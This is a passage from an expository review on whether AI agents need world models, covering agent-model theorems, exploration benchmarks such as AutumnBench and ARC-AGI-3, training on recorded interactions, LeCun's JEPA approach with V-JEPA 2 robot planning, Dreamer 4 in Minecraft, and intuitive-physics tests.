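The reason is that the agent only has to know which action is best. If a left turn works 90% of the time and a right turn 80%, the agent turns left, but it would do the same if the figures were 9% and 8%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions work equally well, so every choice is perfect whatever the probabilities are.

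Theorem 2 doesn't show that a base language model lacks a world model, even though the model also predicts only the next token at each step. The theorem's one-step agent outputs only its preferred action, whereas pre-training scores the probabilities a language model gives to the next words, including words that report the result of an action.

### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results, so a possible result had an average probability of at least 0.2. The agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random actions. For each amount of data, the researchers trained ten agents, extracted probabilities from each, and averaged the errors.

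| Random actions in the record | Error with goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point, probably because the agent's own knowledge was limited. It had taken 10,000 actions, trying each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an error of about 0.03 is roughly what that many tries should produce.

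The experiment also relaxed the theorem's strictest condition. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities because the agents did well on average. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit learned model, so the result shows that the procedure can find an existing model and isn't evidence against Brooks. A stronger test would apply the procedure to agents built without an explicit model.

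### Chance and hidden states

Most real agents don't see everything and don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Two papers from 2026 extend the result to such agents.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows policies that choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the horn and the lights, and carries out its choice well, already gets at least half the best possible success rate, while its choices reveal nothing about the corner. The guarantee is also looser, with the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 and P = 0.5 rising from 0.10 to about 0.18. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, such as "make the turn three times in a row, or miss it five times in a row", are enough for deterministic agents with failure rates below one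 half.

He also proves that the result survives when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nothing penalises delay. After its first action, the agent can drive around at random until it happens to have tried the corner 25 times, so it only needs to know which half of the goal is more likely. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

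Nayebi (2026) considers goals of that kind in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. Suppose two cars are in the same dark tunnel, one heading east and the other west, and each driver can see only the tunnel wall. If both drive on for a minute, the eastbound car comes out by the river with probability 0.9 and the westbound car with probability 0.1. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories must bet the same way in both cars. It wins 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, when it could have won 90% in both, so its average failure rate is 0.44. An agent with a much lower rate must remember which way it was going.

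Bets at even odds reveal only whether the agent thinks an outcome is more likely than not. The agent bets on rain whether it puts the chance at 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that such bets can't generally recover the agent's probabilities, so he adds a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance of winning at which the agent switches to the lottery reveals its probability for the outcome.

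His theorems assume only that the agent's average failure rate across the tested goals is low, which is much more realistic than assuming it succeeds at every goal. But they guarantee only that the agent has the knowledge those goals require. An agent with a narrow set of goals may need only a "value-equivalent" model, one that is accurate just about what affects its rewards.

If the agent sees the full state and its choices set its actions from outside, the recovered probabilities are of the "do" kind, like the visitor's chance on the bridge. But Nayebi also shows that they don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a car turned left at the icy corner and slid. Knowing that left turns fail 30% of the time and right turns 20% isn't enough to tell whether this car would also have slid on a right turn, because that depends on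 whether the same patch of ice causes both kinds of slide.

### Changed environments

A transition model can also leave out the direction of causation between things that happen at the same time. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables, X and Y, where X influences Y. An agent can reach any goal by using the probabilities of the next pair of values to plan, and almost all such probabilities are consistent with either X influencing Y or Y influencing X. The agent would need to know the direction only if someone interfered with one of the variables.

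Richens and Everitt proved the theorem for that situation in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agent sees some of the variables, is told how the environment has changed, and makes a single decision without a chance to retrain. If it makes the best decision after every change that sets or shifts a variable, and after every random mixture of such changes, its decisions are enough to work out which variables influence which and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that affects how well the decision turns out, including those the agent can't see. The only exceptions are environments with very finely balanced probabilities.

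For example, a sailor with the barometer from the previous section, whose needle follows the air pressure, stays in port if a storm is more likely than not. When the needle is low, he normally stays because the chance of a storm is 0.8. If he hears that someone forces the needle down every morning, he should sail because the chance is then 0.2. A sailor who thought the needle caused storms would still stay in port, so the decision shows which causal model a sailor has.

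Mixtures supply the numbers. Pressure is low on a quarter of all days, and a fifth of all days bring a storm. If someone forces the needle down on a fraction q of mornings and the sailor sees a low reading, then

P(storm | needle low) = 0.2 / (0.25 + 0.75q).

This falls to one half at q = 0.2, so a sailor with the right model starts to sail when the fraction passes 20%. Other mixtures have different switching points, and all the switching points together determine the whole causal model.

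As with the other theorems, small mistakes by the agent lead to small errors in the recovered model, although weak causal links may be missing from it. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to relearn her job. To keep judging their risks well after any such change, she must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

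However, neither the sailor nor the doctor changes what they are judging. The sailor's decision doesn't affect the weather, and the doctor is only sorting patients by risk. Richens and Everitt restricted the proof to such decisions for simplicity and expect it to extend to others. Their theorem therefore covers systems that classify or predict and never act on the world. It requires a system to judge well after a change, however it acquired that ability.

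The theorem limits what a learner can get from poor data. A diary of needle readings and storms fits both causal theories, so no amount of training on it can guarantee that a sailor will cope with every change. Richens and Everitt note that an agent trained by reward will also fail if its data don't determine the causes.

### Do the theorems support the agency claim?

Someone might argue for the agency claim like this:

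1. A sufficiently general agent must contain an accurate world model.
2. Today's language models are not sufficiently general agents.
3. Therefore they lack an accurate world model, and becoming such agents would give them one.

The theorems show that general competence is enough to imply a model, but not that it is the only way to have one, so the first half of the conclusion doesn't follow. Every good taxi driver in a town knows its streets, but so does the person who drew the street map, who may never have driven. In Nayebi's version for hidden states, the environment carries out a listed series of actions and the agent only bets on the result, so the theorem would apply equally to a forecaster who never chose an action.

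The second half is true but uninformative. If a language model became an agent of this kind, it would have a world model, because it couldn't have met the standard without one, but it would still have to learn that world model from somewhere. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. In their experiment, the agents learned from a record of random actions unrelated to their goals, and a passive learner could have built the same model from the same record.

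The theorems limit how wrong an agent's model can be, but they don't compare agents with predictors. The limit is also often loose. For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent at depth 51 could still be off by 0.10, while a forecaster who counted the results of 10,000 recorded tries would typically be off by about 0.005.

There is still a weaker argument for acting. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many varied goals pushes a system towards a world model, because it can't do well on all of them without one. Rewarding a system for making the turn, finding the engineer and coping with a closed road may therefore produce a better model than rewarding it for predicting the usual traffic. But the benefit comes from varied demands, which an agent that only ever made the same few trips would not face. Training that tested a predictor on every action in every state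 would create the same pressure towards a world model.

The theorems may also apply to the systems that the agency claim criticises. A language model that uses tools takes a goal and a history and returns an action, so if it performs well on a wide enough range of deep goals, it too must contain a world model. Defenders of the claim who accept that such a model is a general agent have to stop saying that it lacks a good world model, while those who deny that it is one can't use the theorems to show what it lacks.

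How far the assumptions hold for these systems is uncertain. A language model usually picks its words partly at random and sees only the files it opens, which the 2026 extensions partly allow for. It can also delete something it can't restore, which breaks the condition that every state is reachable, and the software it works with may change, which breaks the condition that the probabilities stay fixed. Its failure rate, δ, is harder to estimate. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which would put δ at no more than 0.5 on average for tasks of that length. But those tasks don't test the either-or choices on which the proofs depend. A language model could finish most of them and still choose badly between the horn and the lights in an environment it had never read about.

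## How well language-model agents learn unfamiliar environments

The proofs in the previous section show what a capable agent must know about its environment, but not how well a language model learns an environment it has never read about. Two recent benchmarks measure this with small games invented for the purpose. The model starts without the rules and has to explore, work out what its actions do and then use what it has found. This makes the games the closest thing so far to a direct test of the agency claim. They aren't a complete test, because the leading models have already trained on both text and the results of their own outputs, and their weights stay fixed while they play.

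### Free exploration, then a test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a benchmark built from 43 small worlds. Each is a grid, usually 16 cells by 16, in which coloured objects follow hidden rules. Some worlds imitate growing plants or sandcastles, and others resemble Atari games. The player can press the arrow keys, click a cell, wait, or reset the world. This exploration phase has no score or time limit, and the player decides when to end it.

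The player then takes a test. Each world has three, which makes 129 in all:

- *Prediction.* The player watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered, and picks what is under the cover at the end from six options.
- *Change detection.* One of the rules changes partway through a new game, and the player has to identify the first moment at which the change shows.
- *Planning.* The player has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without any resets.

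The first two tests come close to scoring the player's model of the world itself, and not just its success at a task.

The human score was 90.2%. Of the first five models, o3 scored highest at 27.5% and Qwen3-235B lowest at 15.7%. A later revision of the paper adds Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, which scored 39.9%. It scored 55.8% on planning and 44.2% on prediction, but only 19.8% on change detection. In 12 of the 43 worlds, every model scored zero on every test.

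The human figure overstates how well a typical participant did, though. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 participants online and had 20 of them attempt each problem. Because some participants made little effort, the researchers used the 80th-percentile score on each problem. A problem that six people out of 20 solved therefore counts as solved. If every participant had a 35% chance of solving each right-or-wrong problem, this method would still give a human score of about 88% on those problems. The models had one attempt at each problem. The gap between a model and a typical participant may therefore be much smaller than the gap between 40% and 90%.

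On the planning tasks, a baseline agent that pressed keys and clicked cells at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the first five models.

### Poor experiments and stubborn beliefs

Warrier and colleagues trace the gap to two weaknesses, the first in exploration. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat almost the same moves. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical sequences, their moves before and after a reset scored 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating a sequence with one change is a controlled experiment, the kind of strategy that Lampinen and colleagues' networks had learned from records of an expert.

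In one world, a blue cell apparently moved about by itself. Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, watched the cell move, and wrote in its notebook that the left key moved it right and the other three keys moved it left. In the test recording, the cell moved on turns when the player did nothing. Claude had apparently mistaken the cell's own movement for an effect of its key presses, like the sailor who thought he caused storms by pushing the barometer needle. Waiting a few turns would probably have exposed the mistake. Claude had plenty of room for more experiments, since its full record of a problem took up an average of 1.3% of the text it could process at once.

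The second weakness is revising beliefs. Models often noticed that the test contradicted a rule they had written down, but still used the old rule for their prediction. This may matter more than exploration. Claude 4 Sonnet saw 82.5% of the rules operate at least once while exploring, not far below the human figure of 92.5%, yet it scored only 25.6%. Within each model, seeing more of the rules correlated only modestly with higher scores (0.29 to 0.40). Warrier and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that resets cause better learning.

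A simple program given the true rules of every world still did worse than people on all three kinds of test. Its planner looked no more than ten moves ahead, and chance affects what happens in 17 of the worlds. Some of the language models' failures may likewise come from using a decent model of the world badly.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is harder in that the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. It succeeds the grid puzzles described earlier and has 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has a few keys whose effects are not explained, and can sometimes click a cell. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge from text should help very little. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

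The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, with a no smaller than h, the model scores

(h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
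|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | No harness | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The March figure is the foundation's April recalculation of the best score at release. The others come from its posts on Claude Opus 5 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

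A run stops when the model has used five times as many actions as the median person. A model that finished every level just before that point would score roughly 4%, so the March models must have failed to finish most levels. A model would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, but it could also get that score by matching people on some games and failing on others. The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

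Scores rose enough within six months that the March results no longer support the conclusion that language models can't learn a new world by exploring it. The cause of the rise is harder to establish. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on large numbers of similar games, and the foundation believes something like this happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the number code for colours from those puzzles even though its prompt never mentioned it. If developers did let their models play thousands of practice games, part of the rise would be evidence for learning by acting, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

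Some of the original difficulty may have come from reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text. In these versions, the best human run no longer took fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro's best run, though the games were only roughly equivalent because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. *ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that perception wasn't what held the models back. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, so it must have been able to read the frames. But a harness can also help a model make sense of a grid, so this result doesn't show whether perception was a problem without one.

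Other systems did fairly well on such games before language models did. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best system before the March release was StochasticGoose, an image-processing network that used reinforcement learning and reached 12.58%. That result is from an earlier round, so it can't be compared directly with the scores in the table. It fit Sutton's view that an agent that learns from its own actions doesn't need human text, but language models later did much better.

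### Where the model of the game is kept

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day with the same weights. The first score came from the foundation's provider-neutral harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. In the second run, the harness used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it receives at each step.

Suppose that on the first level the model finds that a red block opens a gate. Its weights don't change, so the finding exists only in the context, either in the record of play or in a note. *VISTA* (2026), which tests its own harness on the public games, points out that an agent has to carry such knowledge from one level to the next while the game adds new objects and constraints. A long game produces more text than the model can usefully reread, so some of it has to be left out. If the finding about the red block is lost,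 the model has to rediscover it, and the extra actions lower its score.

The difference of 37 percentage points therefore can't come from what the network learned in training. The weights give the agent a general ability to form and test ideas about a game, while its model of this particular game is largely in the context, and the harness affects how much of it is kept. The foundation's comparison doesn't show which of OpenAI's features mattered, and some of them may have helped the model reason as well as remember.

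Astra clearly can learn an unfamiliar environment from the results of its own actions. The definition proposed earlier counts notes as lasting learning, so by that definition a model and its harness can together be truly agentic. But without the notes, the network contains no more information about the game than it did before the first move, which is Sutton's complaint about fixed weights.

Some harness results don't have this meaning. The Duke harness that raised Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game left it at 0.0% on another. Researchers designed such harnesses around a few public games, so the strategies contain some of the designers' knowledge of how these games work. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard for that reason.

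### Learning from recorded actions

Training can put a model of an environment into the weights instead. Zhu notes that language models predict the consequences of actions better after training on records of interaction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *From Word to World*. They had GPT-4o act in several text environments, including ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (simple science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (an online shop). They then trained small base models to predict the environment's next response from the history and the latest action. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

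| Correct predictions (%) | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on GPT-4o's records | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

The small model learned all this without taking any actions. Part of its lead comes only from wording, because a model can know that a drawer will open and still phrase it differently from the program. Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%, and they are unlikely to have taught it much science. But the trained model had learned more than wording, because when agents used it in place of ALFWorld, their success rates stayed close to those in ALFWorld itself, even with room types that were missing from its training data.

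Training on more varied behaviour made the model more reliable when agents departed from the usual course of action, as with the taxi routes in Manhattan. The researchers trained one model on 4,000 SciWorld episodes by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes by each of four agents. They then let further agents plan inside each model and replayed the plans in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini's plans worked 49% as often as its normal play when it used the model trained on GPT-4o's episodes, and 81% as often when it used the model trained on the mixed episodes. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded at all, so the difference is between success rates of only 6% and 10%. The average ratio for the four agents that had supplied none of the data rose from 83% to 91%.

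These predictions also helped agents. In WebShop, buying a product ends the episode. When GPT-4o could check up to ten intended purchases against the trained model before buying, its success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. The conference version, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), also reports a 15% gain on SciWorld for agents that learned to predict the environment before reinforcement learning.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones, and uses more than ten million recorded interactions. If an agent runs a Python script, for instance, the model has to predict the output, even if that is an out-of-memory error. The model first learns to predict responses directly, then to reason before it predicts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards predictions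 that agree with what happened. Its accuracy on recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reportedly rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. That would cut its errors by 28%, well short of the halving suggested earlier as a standard for "far better".

The Qwen Team reports that this training improved performance on seven agent benchmarks when done before the usual agent training. Agents that practised in the simulated environments also improved more than agents trained only in real ones, partly because the simulator could produce awkward situations on request.

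The last stage uses reinforcement learning, but the model never acts on a terminal or a phone. It outputs a prediction, and the right answer comes from the record. The records come from other agents working on the team's machines, from public logs, and from data the company had built up while developing earlier models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* is therefore good evidence that data about actions is valuable, but it doesn't show that the learner itself has to act.

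### Learning from one's own actions

In Wang, Li and colleagues' *ENVRL* (2026), the learner does act. Ordinary reinforcement learning tells an agent only whether it completed the task, and ignores most of what the environment returned along the way. Wang and colleagues added two exercises based on the agent's own latest attempts, predicting the next state from the current state and the action, and working out which action led from one state to the next. Training minimises

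L = L_RL − λ₁ log P(next state | state, action) − λ₂ log P(action | state, next state),

averaged over the agent's steps. L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as training goes on.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method had a success rate on ALFWorld of 72.8% without the exercises and 77.4% with them. On WebShop, the rates were 56.8% and 67.0%. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were under three points, about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. The agents trained without the exercises also acted and saw what their actions did, so that experience contained information they hadn't learned from reward alone, and that agents could learn through a form of next-token prediction.

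*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the environment from training. The model calls a tool, such as an airline's booking system, then makes up the tool's reply itself and continues from there. Another language model judges whether the whole attempt succeeded. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.7%, against 31.2% after standard reinforcement learning and 30.0% before either kind of training. With separate networks for the agent and the tool, the score was 35.5%, so sharing one network added little.

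Training gave the model no information about how a real booking system responds, except what the judge's scores reflected. Most of what it used must have been in its weights already, which is relevant to whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or brings out existing ones. The method also cannot directly correct the model's errors about how a tool behaves. If the model invents a reply that no real system would give, its next steps build on that reply as if it were true, much as the chatbot's later answers did with its statement about cheeseburgers. Xu and colleagues recommend real execution and checking wherever mistakes have consequences.

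### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether acting gives a language model a better world model than reading about someone else's actions. *From Word to World* measures how well its learner predicts, but the learner never acts. *ENVRL* has a learner that acts, but it reports how often the learner succeeds, not how well it predicts, and it doesn't compare the learner with a copy trained on another agent's records. *EnvACE* also reports only success.

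The comparison proposed earlier would settle it. One copy of a network would learn from its own actions, and another would learn from the same number of recorded episodes of someone else's actions.

The "somebody else" has to behave differently from the first copy. If the second copy received the first one's episodes, in the same order and with the same prediction exercises, the two would end up with identical weights, so in this kind of training acting can only help by changing which data the learner gets. A copy that goes where its predictions are worst might collect much better data than an expert's records. But a copy that only pursues its goals might collect worse data, because it will stop visiting most of the environment once it finds a reliable way to succeed. The test should therefore include at least one set of records from an expert and one from a varied group of agents.

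Much of the equipment already exists. *ENVRL* and *From Word to World* both use ALFWorld and WebShop and train Qwen2.5 models. With the settings Wang and colleagues describe, one training run produces 19,200 episodes (16 × 8 × 150) of the model's own behaviour. In ALFWorld, the accuracy of the models trained on GPT-4o's records levelled off at around 20,000 episodes.

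## Systems trained to predict the physical world

The household tasks in ALFWorld are written as text, so a model can predict them almost perfectly and still know little about how a real drawer sticks. Yann LeCun considers this kind of gap the main problem with language models. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that "understand the real world" and can remember, reason and plan. He wants these systems to learn largely from video.

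### LeCun's argument

LeCun's public statements of 2026 add up to roughly this argument:

1. A system can't plan unless it can predict the results of its actions.
2. Text records only a small part of what happens in the physical world.
3. Most of what happens there is much harder to predict than the next word, so a method that works for words won't work for it.
4. Language models learn mostly from text, by predicting the next word.
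5. Therefore they lack the world model that planning requires, and making them larger won't supply it.

LeCun defended the first premise in Seoul on 12 October 2026, asking how anyone could otherwise make sure that a system would act safely or accomplish its task (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He was describing a transition model. Sutton wants one too, but LeCun's premise doesn't require the learner to have acted.

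In support of the second premise, LeCun claimed in Paris in July that a young child learns more about the world by looking around than the largest language model learns from everything written on the internet (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has spent about 17,500 hours looking by the age of four. However, the amount of data is a poor measure of what it teaches. Most of what a child sees repeats what they saw a moment earlier, while a sentence such as "glass breaks when you drop it" sums up many observations. Children also pick things up and drop them, so the comparison doesn't show how much they learn from watching alone.

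As evidence for the third premise, LeCun points to what machines still can't do. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, Jo (2026) reports him saying that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. He also said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but the teenager has spent many years seeing and moving before that. The robots' failures also count against every current method, including LeCun's own.

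The fourth premise has weakened as language models have taken in pictures and video. LeCun seems to accept this. According to Jo, he said in Seoul that the models capture knowledge from text, images and video well but lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. If so, the problem is more what they learn to predict than what they train on.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

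Suppose a camera films the bridge in the town, and a network has to predict the next few seconds. If it predicts pixels, training penalises it for every ripple on the river that it misplaces, although the ripples are unpredictable and don't matter to drivers. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of the video. This representation is a set of vectors that can leave out the ripples but keep the lorry.

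Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a team that included LeCun, trained the best-known network of this kind. An encoder E turns video into vectors. The researchers hide patches of a clip, and a predictor P has to work out the vectors of the hidden patches from the visible ones. If x is the visible part, y the full clip and Δ the positions of the hidden patches, training minimises

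‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

the total difference between the predicted and actual vectors. The encoder could make this zero by giving every video the same vectors, which would be useless. To prevent that, the target comes from a second encoder, Ē, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, and training can't adjust the target directly to make it easier to hit.

The robot results in *V-JEPA 2*, described below, are some evidence that this works better than predicting pictures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also cites a probing study which found that prediction, not image reconstruction, makes a video model's internal representations relevant to action. But the standard predictor produces only one answer, so it can't give separate probabilities for the car in front turning left or right. The review mentions a probabilistic version, which researchers have so far checked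 only in theory and on toy problems.

### Planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, almost 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old has been awake. After this training, its five best guesses about a cook's next action in kitchen videos included the right one 39.7% of the time (averaged over kinds of action), compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which used a language model. But the internet videos didn't record actions in a form a robot could use, so at this stage V-JEPA 2 couldn't predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm.

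Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm operated by remote control. The recordings included the arm's movements but not the operator's goal or whether the operator achieved it. The predictor had to produce the encoder's vectors for the view a quarter of a second later, given the current view, the arm's position and a movement.

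To give the arm a task, someone shows it a photograph of the goal. The encoder turns the photograph into vectors z_g, and a search looks for the movement a that minimises

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where z represents the current view and s is the arm's position. The search tries 800 random movements, keeps the ones whose predicted results come closest to the goal, and tries 800 more near those. After ten rounds the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again. In one example the correct movement was 10 cm, and the predictor rated a movement of about 5 cm in the same direction as best. A mistake like that does little harm because the arm can correct it on the next step.

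Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. When the researchers planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had also trained on robot recordings, each movement took four minutes to plan, even with a tenth as many candidates. With Cosmos, the arm never picked up an object and placed it elsewhere.

They also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Octo, a controller that learned to imitate recorded robot movements. Neither system had trained on data from the two laboratories where the tests took place.

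| Success rate (%) | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65 / 25 | 15 / 0 |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75 / 75 | 15 / 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80 / 65 | 15 / 10 |

Each figure for V-JEPA 2-AC comes from only ten trials per laboratory. The researchers also helped the system by trying several camera positions until one worked well and, for the last task, by supplying two photographs of intermediate stages in addition to the final goal.

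Its successor needs only the final photograph. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on top of a newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. They used 6,692 hours of recorded robot activity (15,022 hours of video, counting each camera separately), over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. As training computation increased, models learned first to move the arm, then to move it without dropping an object, then to go round an obstacle. No model could push an object towards a target until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. On the real arm, only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping something.

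### Minecraft from recorded play

In the video game Minecraft, players dig, build and make tools in a new, randomly generated world each time. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned to find diamonds without playing the game during training.

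They first trained a transition model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions. It predicted compressed representations of the next frames, which a decoder could turn back into pictures. They then trained the network to imitate the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, the agent practised inside the transition model. It chose actions, the model generated the results, and reinforcement learning made the more successful choices more likely.

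In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's earlier agent, which had trained on about 100 times as much video, rarely got further than making sticks. These scores come from the real game, where skills that mainly exploited the transition model's mistakes would have failed. The model must therefore have been accurate enough about the parts of the game these tasks depend on.

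The researchers also let people play inside the transition model, and the players completed 14 of 16 set tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. When someone placed a few blocks in that earlier model, it soon filled the scene with large structures the player had never built. Players who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, so the model predicted what players tend to do instead of what this player's actions would cause. The traffic log's forecast for the visitor was wrong for the same reason.

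Two decisions about Dreamer 4's training probably helped it avoid this. At the imitation stage, Hafner and colleagues trained the agent to copy players only from stretches of play in which someone completed a task, but they trained the transition model on stretches picked evenly from all the recordings so that its predictions wouldn't become too optimistic. They also hid the player's current task from the transition model, so its predictions could depend on what the player did but not directly on what the player was trying to do.

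### Who did the acting

Dreamer 4 practised by choosing actions and learning from results predicted by its own transition model. The researchers kept that part of the network frozen during practice, so the agent's choices improved but its model of Minecraft, learned entirely from human players' gameplay, did not change.

Hafner and colleagues also measured how much of that play needed a record of the actions. They trained versions of the transition model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of those hours. They then used two standard measures of similarity to compare the predicted frames with the real ones. On a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them, 10 hours of actions gave 53% on one measure and 75% on the other. With 100 hours, the figures were 85% and 100%. When they supplied actions only for the game's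 ordinary landscapes, the model still reached 76% and 80% on the two measures when tested in two other regions that look completely different.

So the transition model learned mostly from watching, and a small sample of actions was enough to connect what it learned to the controls. This result doesn't extend to the whole agent, which learned to play from recordings that all included actions. RoboJEPA's predictor also trained entirely on recordings with actions, and Zholus and colleagues didn't test it with fewer of them, so the two robot projects don't show how much action data is enough.

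None of these systems chose the actions its world model learned from. A robot that plans with V-JEPA 2-AC pursues a goal, acts and uses feedback, but its predictor learned passively. Training a system on the physical world is therefore different from making it agentic. If one of these systems turned out to model reality far better than a language model, that would support LeCun's case for video but not Sutton's case for acting.

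Acting can also produce a usable model. An earlier version of the agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned its model from its own play, with no human data. Every copy trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. But nobody has yet given the two versions the same prediction test, so their success at finding diamonds doesn't show which has the better model of the game.

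### Tests of intuitive physics

If a network learns how objects behave by watching them, it should detect when they behave impossibly. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. Some break one of four rules that people learn very early: objects don't change shape, jump from place to place, pass through each other or vanish when something hides them.

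The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls with or without a brick in its way. If there is a brick, the ball should bounce off it and can't carry straight on. If there is no brick, the ball can carry straight on but can't suddenly change course. Because each path is possible in one video and impossible in another, a network can't pass by learning which paths look unusual.

The researchers asked language-and-vision models whether each video was plausible. They measured the prediction error of networks that predict video, assuming that an impossible event should increase it. Guessing would score 50%.

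| Accuracy (%) | Original IntPhys (simple scenes) | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8 | 53.2 |

The human figures are majority votes among three people, and the models' figures on the main set are their best results from many runs, so both somewhat overstate typical performance. The gap between them is still very large.

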